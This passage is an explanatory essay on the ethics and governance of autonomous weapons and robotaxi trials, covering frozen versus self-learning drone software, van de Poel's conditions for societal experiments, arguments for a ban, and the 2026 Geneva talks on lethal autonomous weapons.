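The simplest alternative is to freeze the software before the weapon enters service, so that one review covers every drone. Freezing also makes Kwik's reports more useful, because a software fault found in one platoon's drone is present in all the others. If each drone had learned separately, commanders could not tell whether another platoon's accident was relevant to their own drones.

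Freezing a system's software slows its adaptation. Kwik compares online learning with spam filters, which must keep adjusting as spammers change their methods. Suppose a frozen drone hits its target 70% of the time until the enemy finds a countermeasure after two weeks, and 20% of the time after that. If a retrained, tested and reviewed version that restores the original rate is ready eight weeks after the drone was deployed, the drone averages 32.5% over those eight weeks. Shortening the cycle to four weeks raises the average to 45%. A drone that learned during use might recover within days, but its new behaviour would be unreviewed, and the enemy would have supplied some of the data it learned from.

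A low hit rate can also harm civilians, since a drone that misses its target may hit something else. Even so, freezing is easier to defend for weapons that can kill bystanders, because a state can recover much of the lost speed through frequent, reviewed updates but cannot easily make up for the lack of a reliable review.

### People who did not agree to take part

Legal approval does not settle whether it is fair to expose people to a trial. In medical research, doctors normally ask each subject for informed consent. A robotaxi company can ask its passengers, but it cannot ask every pedestrian its cars will meet. For example, the woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test.

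In 2016 the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel published sixteen conditions for acceptable experiments with new technology in society. He based them on four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Asking everyone affected is seldom practical, so he replaced individual consent with weaker protections, including informing people, getting approval from a democratically legitimate body, and letting those affected influence the experiment or withdraw from it.

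The table applies most of his conditions to a robotaxi pilot and to the first use of an autonomous weapon in combat.

| Condition | Robotaxi pilot | Autonomous weapon in combat |
|---|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn the same thing | Met only after thorough simulation and track tests | Met only after range tests and exercises against people playing the enemy |
| Someone monitors the risks | Practical, because the cars record their journeys | Difficult if the weapon destroys itself or loses its link |
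| The organisers can and will change or stop the trial | The company can recall its cars, but loses money | Commanders can stop, but may lose a military advantage |
| The organisers contain the risks and expand gradually | They can limit streets, speeds and hours | They can limit areas and targets, but one error may kill |
| Society can reasonably expect to benefit | Fewer crashes, if the cars drive well | The attacking state may benefit, but civilians near the target may not |
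| The people affected know about the trial | Publicity and marked cars help | A warning may also help the enemy |
| A democratically legitimate body approves it | A regulator can do so | The attacker's own government can, but it does not represent civilians elsewhere |
| The people affected can influence it or withdraw | They can complain, but can hardly avoid the streets | They have no say and may be unable to leave |
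| Vulnerable people get extra protection | Possible, for example near schools | Possible in part, for example near hospitals |
| Risks and benefits are fairly shared, and harm is reversible or compensated | Insurance can pay for injuries, but not undo a death | Payment is uncertain, and a death is irreversible |

The other conditions concern clear responsibilities, a flexible set-up that does not lock society into the technology, and society's resilience. Waymo's cars reduced that resilience when they blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut.

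A robotaxi pilot can meet most of these conditions if the company has tested its cars well first. It does worst on influence and withdrawal. In two cases, the people closest to the risk did not have the final say. In August 2023 a California state commission allowed two companies to expand their services in San Francisco over the objections of city officials, and Waymo later refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

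The sharing of risk can also be unfair even when the average risk is tiny. Suppose a trial of autonomous taxis in a city of 500,000 people has a 1% chance of seriously injuring a resident, and half of the driving takes place in a district of 5,000 people around the depot. Each person there faces a risk of about one in a million, roughly 100 times the risk for people elsewhere in the city. Those residents may seldom use the taxis. The company could spread its routes more evenly or offer the district something in return, and the city could require either as a condition of the permit.

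Defenders of pilot trials reply that learner drivers also endanger people who have not agreed to the risk. The comparison is fair up to a point. Societies accept learner drivers because they know roughly how often learners crash, and because every experienced driver was once a learner. A company has to show that its cars are likely to bring a similar benefit, and that it has fixed the faults it could find off public roads.

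A weapon in combat fails several of van de Poel's conditions, because the civilians near its targets can neither approve the trial nor leave it. A test on a range can meet most of these conditions. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes one in Sweden in January 2026, in which a drone ranked several objects, chose an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission and started it, and a pilot stood by to take over. But such a test reveals little about how the drone would behave among civilians or against an enemy trying to deceive it.

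### The case for prohibition

Many opponents of autonomous weapons object to any use of war to discover how a weapon behaves. Before each attack, the attacker has to judge whether the target is lawful and how much harm to expect, which requires a good idea of what the weapon will do. If the weapon's makers still need combat to find that out, the attacker cannot make the judgement the law demands, and repairing the weapon later does not make the earlier attack lawful.

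The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, wants binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to use force directly against people, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026). In a working paper for the September 2026 talks, the ICRC (2026) also recommended restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. This would let them target a tank but not a lorry that soldiers have borrowed. The lorry is a target only while soldiers are using it, and software would have to work out whether they were.

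These demands have wide support. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) reports that 96 countries attended a UN meeting in May 2025, where many called for a treaty and most of those wanted a strict ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, many governments and the ICRC also want to require meaningful human control over any autonomous weapons that remain legal.

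The law has never demanded certainty. Shells miss and soldiers mistake civilians for fighters, and Kwik points out that the law judges commanders by what they could reasonably know. But these errors are a weak comparison for faults in autonomous weapons. An artillery crew can look up how widely its shells scatter, whereas the effects of a fault that has not yet appeared are unknown. Unlike one soldier's mistake, a software fault can also spread to every drone of the same model.

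Another reply is that predictability is a matter of degree and depends on the target. TechRadar mentions the Harpy, an Israeli weapon in service since the 1990s, which can find and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. Engineers can describe a radar signal far more exactly than they can describe an enemy soldier. A ban on "unpredictable" weapons would need a threshold, and states would argue about which weapons met it. The ICRC's other proposals partly avoid this difficulty, because it is easier to establish whether a weapon is built to attack people than whether it is predictable enough.

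Some governments argue that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm. Russia took this position in September 2026 and said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, although its statement contained no figures. The claim may be true of some weapons, but it would have to be shown for each one. A state that relied on combat to show it would again face the objection to exposing people to field trials.

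Kwik's proposal supports field trials of weapons less than its title might suggest. It starts with a weapon that reviewers already have good reason to consider reliable, and Kwik writes that refusing to authorise a weapon remains the most effective way to reduce its risks. His framework deals with the faults that remain after honest testing and does not justify sending a weapon to war to find out how it behaves. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for weapons that target people, because their first accident is likely to kill someone, and reporting it afterwards cannot prevent that death. The case is weaker for a weapon that attacks only radars or warships in an area without civilians.

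### What states agreed in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On the night of 4 to 5 September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and Washington had pressed for flexibility, including on human judgement.

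Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, summarised its final text the following week, according to a machine transcript of the session, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that the laws of war apply to it. It also calls for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and clear responsibility. A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

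The element most relevant to emergent behaviour is a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This could rule out a weapon whose main behaviour its makers expect to discover in combat. But the requirement is vague, and late changes removed words that would have made it more specific. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development. A state could now argue that the requirement to understand anticipated effects permits a good deal of unanticipated behaviour.

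Governments already read the text differently. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye says the wording on control and human judgement creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted to use the text as the basis for treaty negotiations. By then 76 states supported such negotiations, including 70 members of the convention. Those 70 are a majority of its members, but the convention decides by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

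The members met again in November 2026 and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Seven countries had proposed treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, says that about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Until states agree on more, the main international check on a new autonomous weapon before it enters service is its own government's review.
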